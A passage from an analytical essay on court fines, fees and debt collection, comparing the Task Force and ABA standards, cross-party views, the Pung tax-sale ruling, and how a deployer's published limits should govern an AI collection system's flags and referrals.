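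An AI system also has to treat the parties evenly. The 2016 and 2023 letters both came from Democratic administrations, and a Republican one withdrew the first. A system that adopted each letter when it was issued but ignored the withdrawal would be following one party. The AI system should record whether each threshold comes from a constitution, statute, court ruling or guidance, and when someone last checked it.

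### Standards from judges and lawyers

In 2016, state chief justices and court administrators set up the National Task Force on Fines, Fees, and Bail Practices. Its current standards, *Principles on Fines, Fees and Pretrial Practices* (2024), contain 37 principles. Nathan Hecht, a retired chief justice of Texas, and Michelle Long, Tennessee's court administrator, led the latest revision, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Updated resources promote fairness in fines, fees, and pretrial practices*.

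The American Bar Association has a separate set of standards, the *Ten Guidelines on Court Fines and Fees* (2018). Its House of Delegates approved them "overwhelmingly", according to the ABA Journal article *ABA adopts guidelines aimed at preventing fines and fees that penalize poverty*. Both sets are most useful for recognizing fee stacking and poverty penalties, and contain little about whether a debt is valid.

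Their clearest threshold is that a court fee should never exceed the actual cost of the service it pays for. The Task Force adds that fees and surcharges should never fund anything outside the justice system. If California's penalties count as surcharges, the $8 that a stop-sign ticket includes for emergency medical services violates that standard.

The two sets of standards differ on how to treat someone who can't pay:

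| Charge or sanction | US Supreme Court and federal appeals courts | Task Force | American Bar Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for a payment plan | No fixed limit | Up to actual cost, with a waiver available | None |
| Interest on a payment plan | No fixed limit | None, even for those who can pay | None |
| Licence suspension | One appeals court allowed it without asking about means | Only after a hearing and a finding that the person chose not to pay | None |
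| Jail | Only if no alternative would serve the state's interest | Same | None |

The Task Force is stricter on interest than the test in the section on poverty penalties, which allows a court to charge what the delay costs it. That cost was $4.20 over six months on the driver's $180 ticket, so a court that follows the Task Force gives up very little on a debt of that size and doesn't have to work out its cost of capital. The court gives up much more on a debt of several thousand dollars that takes years to pay off, and charging for the delay then seems fairer to taxpayers.

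Neither document defines "actual cost". Suppose a clerk spends five minutes setting up a payment plan, which costs the court $3 in wages. If the court adds a share of its software, building and managers' salaries, the figure might be $25. An accountant could defend either number, so the court would have to choose a method before an AI system could apply the threshold. Similarly, the American Bar Association wants courts to compare a debtor's income with a percentage of the federal poverty guidelines, but leaves each court to pick the percentage.

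The standards also bind nobody unless a court or legislature adopts them. They apply to courts, so a hospital or a credit card company can ignore them without breaking any professional commitment. Judges also have an interest in one of the Task Force's principles, that general government revenue should pay for courts in full, because it would give them a safer budget. A legislator who has to find that money may discount the advice. I think the principle is sound anyway, since a judge whose court depends on fines has a reason to impose them.

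Agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it looks. The American Bar Association's commentary repeatedly cites the Task Force's earlier principles, and it also cites the Justice Department's 2016 letter, which Sessions had withdrawn about eight months before. An AI system that treated the letter, the principles and the commentary as three independent sources of support for a threshold would be counting the same evidence more than once, as it would if it counted a single late fee under three markers.

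### Where left and right agree

The Brennan Center's work on court debt appeals mostly to the left, but two conservative groups, the Texas Public Policy Foundation and Right on Crime, helped with the research for its study of collection costs. Texas courts imposed $8.7 billion in fines and fees between 2012 and 2018 and collected about 61%. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, drawing its own conclusion from the study's findings, takes this as a sign that courts set the amounts without considering who can pay. Marc Levin, its vice president for criminal justice, complained in the Texas Observer's *Texas’ Method for Funding Courts is a Colossal Waste of Time* that an "eat-what-you-kill model" of funding distorts the system.

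Libertarians object to the same incentive. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that sues governments over property and economic rights, campaigns against "policing for profit", meaning citations and fines that officials use to raise money. In *IJ Applauds DOJ’s New Guidance to Curb Policing for Profit* (2023), the institute welcomed the Justice Department's second letter and asked the department to go further.

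The Pung family also had supporters who rarely agree. In *Justice Thomas says the quiet part out loud in Pung*, Hunter (2026), writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which defends property rights, calls the ruling disappointing. The progressive Constitutional Accountability Center relied on a different part of the Constitution, the ban on excessive fines, and argued that a penalty meant mainly to encourage prompt payment is still a fine if it partly punishes. In his separate opinion, Justice Thomas took examples of abusive tax sales from briefs by Maryland Legal Aid, which represents poor clients, and the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents business. In the Chamber's example, a $300,000 property sold for $1,213.

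These groups agree most clearly on two markers: poverty penalties that end in jail, and collection that costs more than it brings in. They seldom agree on a numerical limit, but for children they come close to agreeing on zero fees and fines. The R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, lists a 2021 letter in which conservative, centre-right and libertarian organisations support ending fees and fines for young people. The Task Force recommends the same. A system could therefore flag any court fee on a debtor who was under 18 at the time of the offence, but it shouldn't refuse to collect the fee, because many states still allow it.

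### Where the agreement stops

An organization can help with research without endorsing its recommendations. Menendez and colleagues want states to abolish court-imposed fees, fund courts mainly through taxes and scale fines to what each person can pay. The Texas foundation's complaint that courts ignore ability to pay is compatible with those proposals, but also with keeping flat fines and giving poor debtors more time. Someone who dislikes using fines to raise revenue may dislike a tax increase even more. Cross-party agreement therefore provides little support for the regressive incidence marker, which needs that support most.

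The justices' agreement in *Pung* was similarly narrow. All nine accepted that a tax sale has to be fair, but they did not settle what fairness requires. Although several camps supported the family, eight justices joined the part of the U.S. Supreme Court opinion that rejects the arguments for market value, the family's main claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), a libertarian criticism, describes Thomas's opinion as really more of a dissent.

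Local governments have an obvious reason to dissent, since they have to replace any money they stop collecting. In *Pung*, Alito shared their concern. He wrote that counties would have to sell homes themselves or hire estate agents to get a good price, and meanwhile look after empty houses and do without the tax.

Reformers sometimes answer, as Vanita Gupta did when she was US associate attorney general, that local governments may end up with little or no net revenue from fines and fees (Gupta, in *Associate Attorney General Vanita Gupta Delivers Remarks*). The Brennan Center's figures support her for Bernalillo County, which spent more than it collected, but not for Travis County, which had about $17.5 million left after the costs the researchers could count, though the state takes a share of such revenue. A think tank can recommend giving up that revenue without having to say which service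 to cut.

Not all local officials defend the system, however. Aravind Boddupalli of the Tax Policy Center told Pew that some had complained to him that the revenue varies unpredictably from year to year. *States Should Reduce or Eliminate Criminal Fines and Fees*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, describes how states led by both parties have cut fees.

Cross-party agreement has also favoured court fees, which is a more basic difficulty. According to Menendez and colleagues, almost every state has raised its court fees or added new ones since 2008. A system that relied on what legislators agreed on in 2012 would probably have treated those fees as uncontroversial. The result depends on the year and on whether one counts legislators, advocacy groups or judges. Agreement is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding which charges to report, but a poor one for refusing to collect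 them.

### The deployer's own policy

A deployer can avoid these arguments about outside authority by publishing its own limits. Suppose the court that fined the driver announces that it won't send a debt to an agency if the agency's charge would exceed 15% of the amount first due. On her original $180, the limit is $27. The $69 surcharge exceeds that, so the system holds the referral and informs the court. A policy can cover all five markers, even regressive incidence, for which a city could promise to publish each year how much residents at different income levels pay in fees.

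Publishing the limit makes someone answerable for it. The driver can quote the policy when she complains, an auditor can count the files that break it, and voters know which officials chose the figure. A US company that ignores a promise it has published may also face a claim that it deceived consumers. All of this is harder when the limit is a setting inside a vendor's model.

One of the Task Force's principles is that courts should list every charge with its legal authority and the actual use of the money. This list would provide most of the information needed to check for fee stacking. Another is that contracts with outside collectors should require them to follow the applicable rules on notices, sanctions and alternatives to payment. A court could put the same clause in its contract with an AI vendor.

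Letting the deployer set the limit is a weak safeguard because the deployer often keeps the money. North Carolina uses fees to fund half of its judicial budget, according to Menendez and colleagues. In Allegan County, Michigan, half of the court's fees paid for running the courthouse, including the county employees' gym. Officials in Louisiana spent money from a judicial expense fund on two Ford Expeditions and a full-time private chef. A court that depends on its fees could set the limit at 50% instead of 15%. The driver's surcharge would then pass, and the court could still truthfully say that its AI system follows a published policy.

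A clear policy can also be harsh. The Socorro County magistrate charged people after a third missed payment. Anyone could understand and audit that rule, but people went to jail for three days under it.

Laws can reduce the incentive. The National Consumer Law Center's *Confronting Criminal Justice Debt* (2022) proposes capping the share of a local budget that can come from court revenue. Missouri caps the share from minor traffic cases at 20%. Where there is no cap, someone whose budget doesn't depend on the fees should approve the thresholds.

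The deployer's policy should be able to tighten a legal limit but never loosen it. Where the policy is looser than the Task Force's standards, the system can report the difference to whoever approves the policy and then follow the policy. The system should also keep every dated version of the policy. If, a month after the system starts holding referrals, the limit rises from 15% to 50%, an auditor will want to see both figures and the name of the person who approved the change.
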